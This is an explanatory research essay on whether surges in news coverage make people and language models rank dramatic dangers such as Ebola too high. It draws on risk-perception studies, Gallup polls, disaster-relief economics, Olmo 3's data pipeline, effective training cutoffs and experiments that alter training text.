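Suppose people's estimates put a cause at rank 30 of 41 when its actual rank is 10. Its judged relative rank is 29/40, or 0.725, and its actual relative rank is 9/40, or 0.225. The distortion is the difference, 0.5, so people have ranked the cause too high by half the length of the list. A negative distortion would mean they had ranked it too low. Replacing the judged rank with the cause's rank in media coverage gives the media's distortion.

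Distortions in rank can be much smaller than the errors in the estimates behind them. In the 1978 data, tornadoes ranked 10th, counting from the cause with the fewest deaths. The students who knew the road accident figure estimated that tornadoes caused 688 deaths a year instead of 90, but this only moved tornadoes up to 14th, a distortion of 0.10. Heart disease fell only from 40th to 37th, a distortion of −0.075, even though the estimate was far too low. Pachur acknowledges that this makes his test conservative.

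A study that compares rankings of risks instead of absolute estimates can avoid much of the noise that comes from people's difficulty with large numbers. *Judged Lethality* (Fischhoff and MacGregor, 1983) used four formally equivalent formats to ask people how deadly various conditions were. The absolute estimates differed enormously between formats, but the order of the conditions stayed similar.

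Pachur reports his results as Bayes factors. A factor of 8 means that the data are eight times as probable if distortion differs between dramatic and undramatic causes as if it doesn't. A factor of 0.2 means that the data are five times as probable if there is no difference. He treats anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

| Data | People who gave estimates | Bayes factor for a media bias towards dramatic causes | Bayes factor for the same bias in people's estimates |
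|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three together | 204 | 2,430 | 0.14 |

The media clearly overrepresented dramatic causes of death. After adjusting for how common each cause was, Pachur found that the gap in distortion between dramatic and undramatic causes was 0.256 in media coverage, or about ten places in a list of 41. In people's estimates the gap was 0.032, or little more than one place. The original American data did show a bias toward dramatic causes in people's estimates, but the German and Swiss data gave moderate evidence against it.

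The German media result looks weak in the table, but it rises to 62 when Pachur uses the drama ratings instead of his two categories. This matters because the German researchers counted mentions in a newspaper archive, while the Swiss figure and the American one in the table depend on what people remembered seeing or hearing in the media. Pachur also tested the American data using the original newspaper counts and still found the media bias.

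His case against a bias in people's estimates is weaker. Adding eight datasets that had estimates but no media measure gives an overall Bayes factor of 0.40, which is inconclusive. With the drama ratings, the Bayes factor is 0.67, and the estimated effect is small but reliably above zero. People may slightly overestimate dramatic causes, but the data do not support a bias nearly as large as the distortion in the news.

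All three studies had asked participants about deaths among people they knew. Causes that were more common in these social circles received higher estimates, even after Pachur accounted for actual death rates and media coverage. The Bayes factor was 120 for this link and 0.17 for a link with media coverage, which is about six to one against a media link.

Pachur suggests that people keep track of where their examples come from and discount those they saw on the news. This would be sensible, since deaths in people's social circles matched the national ranking of causes of death somewhat better than media coverage did. However, the evidence is a correlation across a few dozen causes, and the researchers did not vary what participants read or whom they knew.

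Lichtenstein and colleagues left out any cause whose death toll varied greatly from year to year, and the later studies reused their list. This research therefore covers only dangers with fairly stable tolls, so we can't infer from it what people would have estimated during a coverage surge, such as the one about Ebola in October 2014.

### What people call urgent

Almost every November since 2001, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans to name, in their own words, the most urgent health problem facing the country. Gallup's *Ebola Ranks Among Americans' Top Three Healthcare Concerns* reports that 17% of 828 adults surveyed from 6 to 9 November 2014 named Ebola. Only the cost of health care (19%) and access to it (18%) ranked higher. Cancer and obesity each got 10%, and heart disease got 2%.

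By then the American scare was nearly over and television coverage was falling. Among people who had never attended college, 22% named Ebola, compared with 11% of those with a degree. In a radio interview carried by KETR (2014), Gallup's editor-in-chief, Frank Newport, said the result reminded him of the influence of news coverage.

The wording of the question made a difference. Gallup's *Ebola Debuts on Americans' List of Top U.S. Problems* (2014) reports a poll from mid-October, when dozens of people were in quarantine and the scare was near its height. Only 5% of respondents named Ebola when asked for the most important U.S. problem of any kind.

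A year later, under 0.5% of Americans called Ebola the most urgent health problem (Riffkin, 2015, *Americans Again Cite Cost and Access as Top Health Issues*). The full series in Gallup (2024) contains several similar rises and falls. The flu rows in the table below cover flu and viruses generally, and the COVID-19 figures come from Gallup (2021).

| Scare | Share naming it that year | Share a year later |
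|---|---|---|
| Anthrax and bioterrorism, 2001 | 22% | 1% |
| Bird flu, 2005 | 10% | 1% |
| H1N1 flu, 2009 | 16% | 1% |
| Ebola, 2014 | 17% | under 0.5% |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 67% | 45% |

No more than 6% of respondents have ever named heart disease since the series began in 1987. Concern about COVID-19 took longer to fade, but the disease was still killing large numbers of Americans in 2021. By 2024, only 3% named any virus. Research!America's *What would you say is the single most important health issue facing the nation?* words the question differently but shows a similar decline, from 51.6% naming COVID-19 in 2021 to 3.7% in 2025.

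Answers to this question don't always reflect heavy coverage. In November 2016, the year of the Zika surge, flu and viruses together got 2%. The poll came three months after the August peak in newspaper coverage, so the concern may have faded by then.

These polls show the rise and fall that the two hypotheses about language models predict, but they don't isolate the effect of coverage. Ebola was a new threat in 2014 and had receded by 2015, so opinion may have followed the danger itself as well as the coverage. People can also reasonably call a small outbreak "urgent" because it could grow, so someone who answered "Ebola" could have known that heart disease kills far more people.

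A poll on the 2026 Ebola outbreak shows how much results depend on what pollsters ask. In late June, about six weeks after Congo confirmed the outbreak, the health policy organization KFF (2026) surveyed 1,321 American adults. Forty percent thought the US government was doing too little to fight Ebola in Africa, 18% thought it was doing enough, and 42% were not sure. Among Democrats, 66% said the government was doing too little, while about half of Republicans and independents were unsure.

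The size of the unsure group suggests that many Americans weren't following the story closely. But KFF did not ask which health problem was most urgent or how many people Ebola had killed, so its results can't be compared with the 17% from 2014. The party split also points to a problem with testing models on questions about funding, because the answers can reflect views about government as well as about the danger.

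### Competing news and disaster relief

To find out whether coverage itself changes priorities, researchers need coverage that varies for reasons unrelated to the danger. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, found such variation in how much other news was competing for coverage at the time.

The paper begins with two storms in India. The first killed 250 people and affected 40,000 when there was little other breaking news. The American networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief money. About a year later, in May 1999, another storm killed 278 people and also affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, whose victims got no relief from the US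 government.

Eisensee and Strömberg analyzed 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. Television networks covered about 10% of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance responded to 19%. Simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would be misleading, because worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid. Officials who have already decided to help may also alert the press.

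They used competing news as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes coverage of a disaster but affects the relief decision in no other way. One instrument was the Olympic Games, and the other was the number of minutes that a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, for example, the top three stories took up an average of sixteen and a half minutes of the half-hour broadcasts on ABC, CBS and NBC.

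In its simplest form, the calculation is a ratio:

effect of coverage on relief = (fall in the chance of relief when other news is heavy) / (fall in the chance of coverage when other news is heavy)

In a hypothetical example, if heavy competing news cut the chance of coverage by 5 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3, the ratio would be 0.6. This would mean that six of every ten disasters that lost coverage to other stories also lost relief.

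Eisensee and Strömberg found that disasters were less likely to receive relief during the Olympics and at other times of heavy news, even after accounting for the numbers of people killed and affected. They estimate that coverage had a large effect on relief. Crises that fill the news could also reduce relief by keeping officials busy, rather than by displacing coverage of disasters. This is much less plausible for the Olympics, and the researchers avoided using elections and American disasters because these affect politics directly.

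News coverage depends on the type of disaster and where it happens. To have the same chance of coverage, a drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano, and a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many as a similar one in Eastern Europe. Garg and Fetzer (2025) found that international reporting still covers earthquakes, accidents and wildfires more than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures, although coverage also rises strongly with the number of deaths.

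### How both findings can hold

Pachur's results and the relief study are compatible because they concern different judgments. To explain their result, Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that coverage may lead citizens to lobby for aid, give politicians a chance at good publicity, signal to officials that the public cares, or make people attach more importance to the disaster. None of these explanations requires anyone to misjudge the number of deaths. The ambassador could have known the correct death toll for both Indian storms and still acted on only one.

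The Gallup question works in a similar way. People asked to name one urgent problem have to think of one, and a month of Ebola headlines brings Ebola to mind easily. When they estimate deaths from heart disease, they can think of an uncle or a neighbour who died of it. A surge could therefore raise a danger on people's list of priorities without changing how many deaths they attribute to it. Pachur notes that his findings don't rule out media influence on the public agenda or on levels of concern.

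This explanation still needs a direct test, since none of these studies asked the same people both questions before, during and after a surge. Research on how risky a danger feels, which is also different from estimating deaths, gives mixed results. Pachur cites a comparison in which Americans' and Hungarians' perceptions differed in line with their countries' media, but also a study over time that found no link between changes in coverage and changes in perceived risk.

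If acquaintances keep people's death estimates from following the news, language models lack that protection, because their pretraining consists only of text and other recorded material. Some of that text could have the same effect, such as mortality tables, medical references and forum posts about a parent's stroke. To predict both headlines and mortality tables well, a model must also learn that the two emphasise different dangers. It may then draw on the tables when asked about deaths and on the headlines when asked about urgency, which would produce the same split in models as in people.

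## How a news surge enters a model's training data

The balance between headlines and mortality tables in a model's training text depends on what the developer collects and discards. Most developers publish little about this, but *Olmo 3* (2025), a report by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI on a family of open models, gives enough detail to trace a burst of news from the web page to the model.

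### From web page to training mix

About 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, builds the archive in separate snapshots. The Olmo 3 developers extracted the readable text from the pages in 104 snapshots, ending in December 2024, and cut the collection down in stages.

| Stage | Web documents left |
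|---|---|
| Pages in the 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After basic filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of long repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| After selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

About one document in 80 survived the filters. The basic filters removed the most, dropping spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols, and everything not in English. The language filter alone can remove a lot of coverage. In *FineWeb2* (2025), which processed almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots, only about 40% of the documents were classified as English. A model trained only on English text would therefore miss what Brazilian newspapers wrote in Portuguese about Zika and learn about the outbreak mainly from American and British coverage.

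In the last stage, the developers sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. To decide how much of each topic to use, they trained many very small models on different mixes and looked for the mix that would give the best results on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge. The chosen mix strongly favoured science, technology and software. News probably became a smaller share of the data, since knowing recent news does little to raise scores on those tests.

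The quality scores may also favour some kinds of news over others. The program that assigned them was trained on examples of good text, including chat conversations and plain-language answers to questions from an online forum. An article explaining how Ebola spreads would probably score higher than a three-line bulletin with the latest case count. Some filters are much stricter. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that the educational version of FineWeb, a large public collection of English web text, keeps only 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

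### Copies and blocked pages

Reprints of a news agency's story usually differ only in the headline and the page around them. Removing exact copies eliminated 67% of the documents that had passed Olmo 3's basic filters, though many of these were repeat visits to the same page. Near-copies need a measure of similarity. Programs usually break each document into short overlapping sequences of words and estimate this ratio:

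similarity = (sequences found in both documents) / (sequences found in either document)

Suppose an agency story contains 500 such sequences. One newspaper prints it in full and adds a local paragraph with 50 more, so the similarity is 500/550, or 0.91. Another keeps half of the story and adds 150 sequences of its own, which gives 250/650, or 0.38. FineWeb's settings target pairs that are at least 75% similar, so they would probably identify the first newspaper's version as a duplicate but not the second's.

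Removing duplicates shrinks a surge but doesn't eliminate it, because independent reports on the same event also survive, and a big story produces many of them. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 for *LLMLagBench*, a test of what models know about recent events. On average, ten outlets had reported each story they selected.

The method of deduplication can change which facts remain in the data. *CCNet* (2019), an early and influential pipeline, found that duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a snapshot. It replaced every number with a placeholder before comparing paragraphs, so two updates on an outbreak that differed only in the death toll would count as the same paragraph, and only one of the tolls would remain. Olmo 3's developers compared whole documents and kept the most recently crawled one from each group of near-copies,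 which should favour later tolls.

Developers also disagree about whether to remove copies across snapshots. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes removing copies aggressively, but comparing the whole crawl at once required too much computation, so its developers split the crawl into 100 parts and removed near-copies within each part. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports a test in which removing copies across all snapshots left only 10% of the text in a 2013 snapshot, and that text had more advertisements and lists of keywords than the 90% removed. FineWeb's developers therefore removed copies within each snapshot separately.

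A model's exposure to a page in FineWeb depends on how long the page stays online. An article about Ebola that a newspaper has kept at the same address since 2014 can enter the dataset once for every Common Crawl snapshot that includes it. A page deleted after a month may appear only once or not at all.

The same processing also affects text about steady causes of death, such as heart disease. Removing copies lowers the surge's share of the training data only if news about the surge is duplicated more often than that text. This seems likely for news agency stories, but websites also copy health advice from one another. There appears to be no published comparison of how much text about each kind of danger is removed at this stage.

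Many news publishers now ask AI crawlers to stay away, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should not visit. Others put their articles behind paywalls. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl removed New York Times articles from recent snapshots because of copyright concerns and stopped collecting them. A count of New York Times articles, such as the one by Our World in Data, may therefore overstate how much of the newspaper's coverage reaches a model.

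Blocking also makes surges from different years hard to compare. Few publishers had reason to block AI crawlers in 2014 or 2016, so a thousand articles about the Hondius in 2026 may have produced less training text than a thousand about Zika did. But some developers pay publishers for access to their archives, so two models with the same cutoff could have trained on very different amounts of news.

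### Text that arrives after the headlines

Scientific papers are a much larger source of training text than Wikipedia. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, academic PDFs supplied 13.6% of the tokens, about 320 times as many as Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks combined (0.04%). The developers also favoured papers over web pages. The number of PDF tokens in the final mix was 83% of the number available, compared with 55% for web pages.

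Many papers about an outbreak appear months or years after news coverage fades, so they extend the surge in the training data. They don't necessarily raise the outbreak's share of the text, because researchers also write a great deal about malaria and heart disease. In a training mix that gives more weight to papers, a danger that got many headlines but little research, such as a single air crash, should make up a smaller share of the text. The share for Ebola and Zika, which both attracted a lot of research, should fall less.

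Wikipedia's 0.04% share understates its importance because other websites copy its articles. The developers of the Falcon models excluded Wikipedia's site from their web data, but Cheng and colleagues still found near-copies of its articles from other sites. Training data can also contain old versions of articles. RedPajama, an open collection, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents that Cheng and colleagues identified in it were versions from before 2023. A model could therefore learn from several versions of the same article about an outbreak, such as the one in Congo, each with a different death toll.

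Later comparisons, such as the mentions of Zika in 2020, add to the total as well, and anniversaries presumably have the same effect.

### Stated cutoffs and effective cutoffs

Text about an event accumulates for years, so the training data of a model trained shortly after the event includes only the earliest of it. A Claude model with a cutoff in June 2026 could have trained on news stories about the Hondius, but on few papers and hardly any retrospectives. People have been writing about the 2014 Ebola epidemic for more than a decade, and crawlers have had many chances to collect that text.

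Different sources in a model's training data can also have different cutoff dates. Olmo 3's web pages run to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023 and its papers from the preprint site arXiv stop in April 2023. It could have learned about an outbreak in the summer of 2023 from news sites, but not from the copy of Wikipedia its developers chose.

Cheng and colleagues showed how large the resulting gap can be. They defined a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. To find it, they downloaded monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version:

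perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the average prediction error that pretraining reduces, so low perplexity means the model predicts the text well. The researchers averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5%, and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff.

Models trained only on the Pile, an open collection from 2020, best predicted Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020. The Pile's creators had deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from that month. RedPajama's training data included Wikipedia from March 2023, but its model best predicted articles as they stood in mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

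Cheng and colleagues searched the training data to find out why. One cause was that new snapshots contain many old pages, so a snapshot from 2023 includes versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. The other was that programs for removing duplicates missed many near-copies, including some that differed only in spacing or citation numbering. A model trained on the Pile without its deliberate extra copies of Wikipedia had an earlier effective cutoff than one trained with them.

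Web crawls still change over time, even though they include old pages. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained small models on Common Crawl text from 2013, 2016 and 2020, then tested them on news sentences from 2011. The later the crawl, the worse the model predicted the old news. This suggests that a news surge can leave a trace tied to its date.

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. *LLMLagBench* uses a model's ordinary answers instead. Pęzik and colleagues compiled 1,713 questions about unpredictable events, roughly seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. A language model drafted candidate questions, and people chose among them. The same language model, in a separate run, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to look for dates after which the average score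 dropped.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Dates of drops in score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 |

The stated date is about right for Grok-4 and ten months too late for gpt-oss-120b. Claude Sonnet 4's result is harder to interpret because its average score fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on text up to early 2023 and later added a more limited selection.

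The refusal rates suggest a different reading, that Sonnet 4 answered less often but was just as accurate when it did. It declined 29% of the questions from before February 2023 and 47% of those from the following period. If refusals scored zero, its answers averaged about 1.75 in both periods. It may have had less text to draw on, or post-training may have made it more cautious about recent events. For gpt-oss-120b, the same average fell from about 0.77 to 0.28, which clearly reflects a loss of knowledge and not only of confidence.

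The date of Sonnet 4's first drop is also suspicious. In the full results, eleven models from nine developers have a drop dated either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training data at the same point by coincidence. The questions may have become harder from that point, or the companies may all have relied on a web source that began to supply less text. Until the cause is known, the last drop is the safer guide to a model's cutoff.

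In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used a newer method based on verb tense. They gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and checked whether the next verb was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implicit current year. Across 13 models without post-training, this year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the method of Cheng and colleagues.

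Verb tense is better for finding when a model's training data stop, while perplexity on old versions of Wikipedia shows which period dominates the text from that source. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with a December 2023 cutoff, had an implicit current year of 2022 but best matched Wikipedia from May 2019. In a study of news surges, the end date determines whether a model could have trained on any of the coverage, and the dominant period gives some idea of how recent most of its text was.

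Asking a model for the date is much less useful. Before post-training, two versions of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, gave answers averaging between 2011 and 2016, although their data ran to 2023. The most common year in phrases like "In [year]" was 2008 in the first stage of their training data and 2010 in the second. Later texts also mention 2008, so these counts don't show when the texts were written. After the first step of post-training, both versions answered 2023.

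Researchers also cannot turn a new model into an old one by telling it that it is an earlier year. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a different year in the instructions, models gave that year as the current one 95% of the time, but their verb tenses matched it less than 2% of the time. A current model told that it is 2013 will probably still draw on what it learned about the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

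### Counting mentions in open collections

When a model's training data is public, researchers can measure exposure directly. They can use search indexes such as infini-gram and WIMBD (What's In My Big Data?) to count how often a word or phrase occurs in collections of trillions of tokens. No totals appear to have been published for Ebola, Zika or malaria, but partial counts for some other diseases show what such totals might look like.

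Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for demographic groups in the Pile. These are the counts for appearances near words for men and women:

| Condition | Near words for men | Near words for women |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 162,974 | 97,676 |
| Coronary artery disease | 42,309 | 34,168 |
| Myocardial infarction (heart attack) | 278,053 | 215,545 |
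| Cardiovascular disease | 261,113 | 243,100 |

Covid-19 had existed for less than a year when the Pile's creators finished collecting text in 2020, but it already appeared near words for men almost four times as often as coronary artery disease did. The web pages in the Pile stop in early 2020, so much of the Covid text probably came from other sources, such as medical papers. The Covid count is the clearest sign in these figures that a new danger can quickly become common in training data, but it is not an example of a salience effect, because Covid was killing huge numbers of people.

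The table also shows that the comparison depends on the choice of terms. A researcher would conclude that Covid had more coverage than heart disease if they counted mentions of "coronary artery disease", but less if they counted "heart attack". A fair comparison requires a full list of synonyms for every danger, including everyday names, medical names and abbreviations, and should count a passage only once even if it uses more than one of them.

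Some words have several meanings. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, who counted mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, warn that "black" near the name of a disease may refer to a colour and not to a person. The word "stroke" has the same problem, since it also occurs in articles about swimming and painting. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, found a practical solution while counting medical abbreviations. They took up to 500 of the documents that contained a term, had a language model judge which ones used it in the medical sense, and scaled up the result:

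estimated documents = (relevant documents in sample / documents in sample) × all matching documents

If two million documents contain "stroke" and 300 of a sample of 500 are about the medical condition, then an estimated 1.2 million of the documents are about it. The same procedure can deal with incidental mentions if the judge decides whether a document is mainly about Ebola or only names it in passing, rather than whether it uses "Ebola" to mean the disease.

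Totals also need a clear unit. Hansen and colleagues report about 2.5 billion disease mentions, but that figure adds together counts from five overlapping lengths of surrounding text. Their counts of disease mentions that fall in the same 100-word stretch as a word for men or women imply a total of only about 20 million. Counting documents, mentions or tokens can also rank diseases differently, because one long report may name a disease hundreds of times.

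Measuring a surge requires a count by publication date rather than crawl date, since a snapshot from 2023 can contain an article from 2014. Many news sites put the date in the page's address or text, so at least part of the coverage can be sorted by month. The count should also cover the mix that the model trained on, including repeats, because many documents can be dropped late in processing. Olmo 3's training mix, for example, left out about two thirds of the web documents that had survived the earlier stages.

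## How frequent mention turns into a higher ranking

News text can affect a model's stated ranking in several ways, which lead to different predictions. A surge in coverage might make a model more likely to mention Ebola without changing its estimate of Ebola deaths. A test that used only one kind of question could miss this effect or mistake it for an error about death tolls.

### Four routes from text to answer

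The simplest route to a higher ranking is for a name to appear more often in the training text. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to how often it follows the same words in that text. Suppose 1,000 passages begin "the most urgent health threats include", followed by "heart disease" in 200 of them and "Ebola" in 20. A model that has learned these proportions gives heart disease a probability of 20% and Ebola 2%. If a surge in coverage adds 250 such passages, all naming Ebola, heart disease falls to 16% and Ebola rises to 21.6%. Ebola now ranks first, even if none of the new passages contains a death toll.

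Real text rarely repeats a phrase so exactly, and models generalise across similar wordings. Still, the example shows why the total number of mentions is only a rough guide. An article that names Ebola as the reason for a cancelled flight probably does little to link the disease with "urgent health threats", while an editorial about what governments should fund probably does more.

A model can also recall death statistics. Fact sheets, encyclopedias and medical papers repeat that malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and a model can learn this figure the way it learns the capital of France. Much of the news coverage of the Hondius outbreak presumably gave the death toll too, so later models should have learned that it killed three people. Heavy coverage of a danger could therefore make a model's estimate of its deaths more accurate while also moving it up an open list.

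Coverage can also spread misleading figures. A model might confuse the CDC's projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases with the number of people who caught the disease, or even the number who died.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can recall two death tolls and compare them instead of giving the name that comes up most readily. This works less well for open lists, because a model can only compare the dangers it has recalled, which may not include diarrhoeal disease, for example.

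*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much reasoning helps models with a different medical task, diagnosing patients from lists of clinical findings. For patients with ultra-rare diseases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro put the correct diagnosis first in 18.6% of cases without reasoning and 22.4% with it. On the 849 cases it answered both ways, the gain was only 1.9 percentage points. Reasoning may help more with death tolls, since comparing two numbers is much easier than recognising a rare disease.

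Finally, post-training can teach a model standard answers about world problems. If graders reward a list that contains climate change, poverty and war, the model may give that list regardless of what was in the news before its cutoff. But post-training could also add a salience effect, because graders follow the news and may prefer answers that mention Ebola during a month of Ebola headlines.

Chen and colleagues' *Cross-Care* gives some idea of how much post-training can change a ranking. It compared how several versions of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model, ranked racial and ethnic groups for each of 89 diseases. Training on example answers, or directly on pairs of better and worse answers, left the order almost unchanged. The order differed noticeably in the chat version, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in a version with extra pretraining on medical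 text. None of these methods brought the rankings closer to the real prevalence of the diseases.

### Predictions for four kinds of question

The table gives the predictions for a danger whose coverage surges while its burden stays the same. Each column shows what would happen if one route alone determined the answer.

| Question | Name frequency | Recalled statistics | Reasoning | Post-training |
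|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open list: "What are the world's most serious health problems?" | The danger appears more often and higher up | No change | Minor dangers drop out, but forgotten ones stay missing | The same standard list before and after |
| Paired choice: "Which is the more serious problem, A or B?" | A shift, mainly between dangers with similar tolls | No change | No change if the model compares deaths | A standard choice, or a refusal to choose |
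| Death estimate: "How many people does A kill each year?" | Little or no change | No change, or a more accurate figure | Implausible figures become rarer | More caveats and ranges |
| Budget: "Divide $100 million among these dangers" | A larger share for the danger | No change | Depends on what the model considers besides deaths | An even split or standard priorities |

A simple formula shows why paired choices may reveal little. Suppose the odds that a model picks danger A over danger B depend on both deaths and mentions:

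odds of choosing A = (deaths from A / deaths from B)^b × (mentions of A / mentions of B)^s

Here b is the weight of deaths and s is the weight of mentions. If b is 1 and s is 0.3, ten times as many mentions of A will double the odds of choosing A. If the two dangers have equal tolls and had equal coverage before the surge, the chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 67%. If B kills 1,000 times as many people, the odds rise only from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and the model will almost always choose B both before and after the surge. These numbers are invented, but with any small value of s the model would still almost always choose B. A comparison between hantavirus and malaria could therefore show no change even if the model has a salience effect.

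In an open list, by contrast, the danger only has to overtake whatever is near the bottom. Even so, a single list from each model may miss a change. If a model always gives the most probable names, a danger's probability can rise a lot without putting it on the list. Asking the same question many times, with some randomness in the answers, would show how often each danger appears.

The best division of a budget depends on more than the number of deaths. A model might give a small outbreak a large share because it could spread, or because money would do more good there. These can be sound reasons, and the model could have learned them from news coverage. Budget shares also have to add up to 100%, so a larger share for one danger leaves less for the others, even if the model's assessment of them has not changed.

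The key prediction is that a surge in coverage may move a danger up a model's list without changing the model's estimate of how many people the danger kills. People show a similar split between what they call urgent and how many deaths they estimate. This result would show that the model had not acquired a false belief about the death toll. If the estimate rose along with the ranking while the real toll stayed the same, the coverage would have distorted what the model had learned about the toll. If neither changed, the surge might have had no effect, or reasoning or post-training might have hidden the effect.

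### Evidence from word counts

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure how much word counts affect a model's answers. It covered 32 BERT-type models, which came before chat assistants and fill in a missing word in a sentence. Given "Barack Obama was born in" and a blank, such a model might fill the blank with the place that appears most often in the same sentences as Obama, regardless of the word "born". In the training text (English Wikipedia and a collection of books), that place was Chicago, although Obama was born in Honolulu.

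Retraining the models on altered text would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated the effect from existing counts. For each subject, they compared the word that most often shared a sentence with it (its top companion) with the runner-up. The web browser Safari, for example, shared 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. They then sorted the pairs into five bands by the number of shared sentences and averaged across the bands:

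P(model picks the word | do(word is the top companion)) = Σ over bands [P(model picks the word | word is the top companion, band) × P(band)]

The "do" means that the formula estimates what would happen if someone made the word the top companion. The effect of the counts is this estimate minus the same estimate for words that are not the top companion.

Being the top companion added 18.5 percentage points to the chance that BERT-base, one of the smaller models, would pick a word. The effect was between 14 and 20 points for the other BERT models and the related ALBERT models, but only 5.8 points for a version of another model, RoBERTa. It also varied greatly with the type of fact, from almost zero for people's occupations to 58 points for product manufacturers. We therefore can't apply a figure from this study to dangers.

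To separate the effect of counts from knowledge, Elazar and colleagues included sentences for which the word that most often appears with the subject was probably the wrong answer. In one example, a model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". A model that always answered correctly would have scored 0.2 on their measure, while one that always chose the most frequently paired word would have scored 100.

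They also measured whether models prefer the word that most often appears with a phrase, regardless of the sentence's subject. This preference is closer to what would happen in an open list, where a model might complete "the deadliest diseases are" with whichever names usually follow it. The effect was 12.4 points for BERT-base and ranged from 3.1 to 16.6 across the other models.

These estimates depend on the assumption that the researchers accounted for everything that influences both the counts and the answers. They acknowledge that this kind of data can't be used to test that assumption. The models are also very small by current standards and were not post-trained as chat assistants.

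### Experiments that change the training data

Changing the training text and retraining the model gives much stronger evidence. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with the OLMo 2 models of about one billion and seven billion parameters. The Allen Institute had published the training data and copies of the models saved during training. The researchers identified facts, such as a country's capital, that a model first answered correctly at a particular point in training. They then went back to an earlier copy, replaced the relevant documents with unrelated ones, and repeated that stretch of training.

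Removing every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", lowered accuracy on those facts but left it 31 to 67 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. When the researchers removed every document that mentioned either half, the models did not learn the facts at all. This replaced 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% in the first case. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so the models had not become worse in general.

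This suggests that counting only passages that contain both "Ebola" and "urgent threat" would miss some of the text that affects how a model ranks dangers. Articles that mention Ebola without that phrase may also contribute, perhaps because a model can connect information from several documents.

Nadkarni and colleagues also used three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and school subjects. For each question that a model had just learned to answer, they replaced the 1,000 documents that matched it best in a keyword search. The table shows the percentage of these questions that the models then answered correctly.

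| Question set | Smaller model, original text | Smaller model, altered text | Larger model, original text | Larger model, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 84.8% | 46.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 65.3% |
| SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 80.6% | 50.6% |

The losses ranged from 12.7 to 41.5 points, but accuracy stayed above the 25% to 28% that a model could get by always choosing the most common answer. Moving relevant documents earlier in training raised accuracy by 7.5 to 47.5 points on questions the models had not yet learned. This change is closer to a surge, which adds text about a subject over a short period.

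Another of their experiments tested gender stereotypes about professions. In sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", OLMo 2 was more accurate when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession. The researchers found documents that mentioned the professions with the strongest bias and swapped the gender of the pronouns. As few as 150 training steps on the altered text reduced the bias. Changing which words appear together can therefore change a model's leanings as well as its factual knowledge, and a salience effect would be one such leaning.

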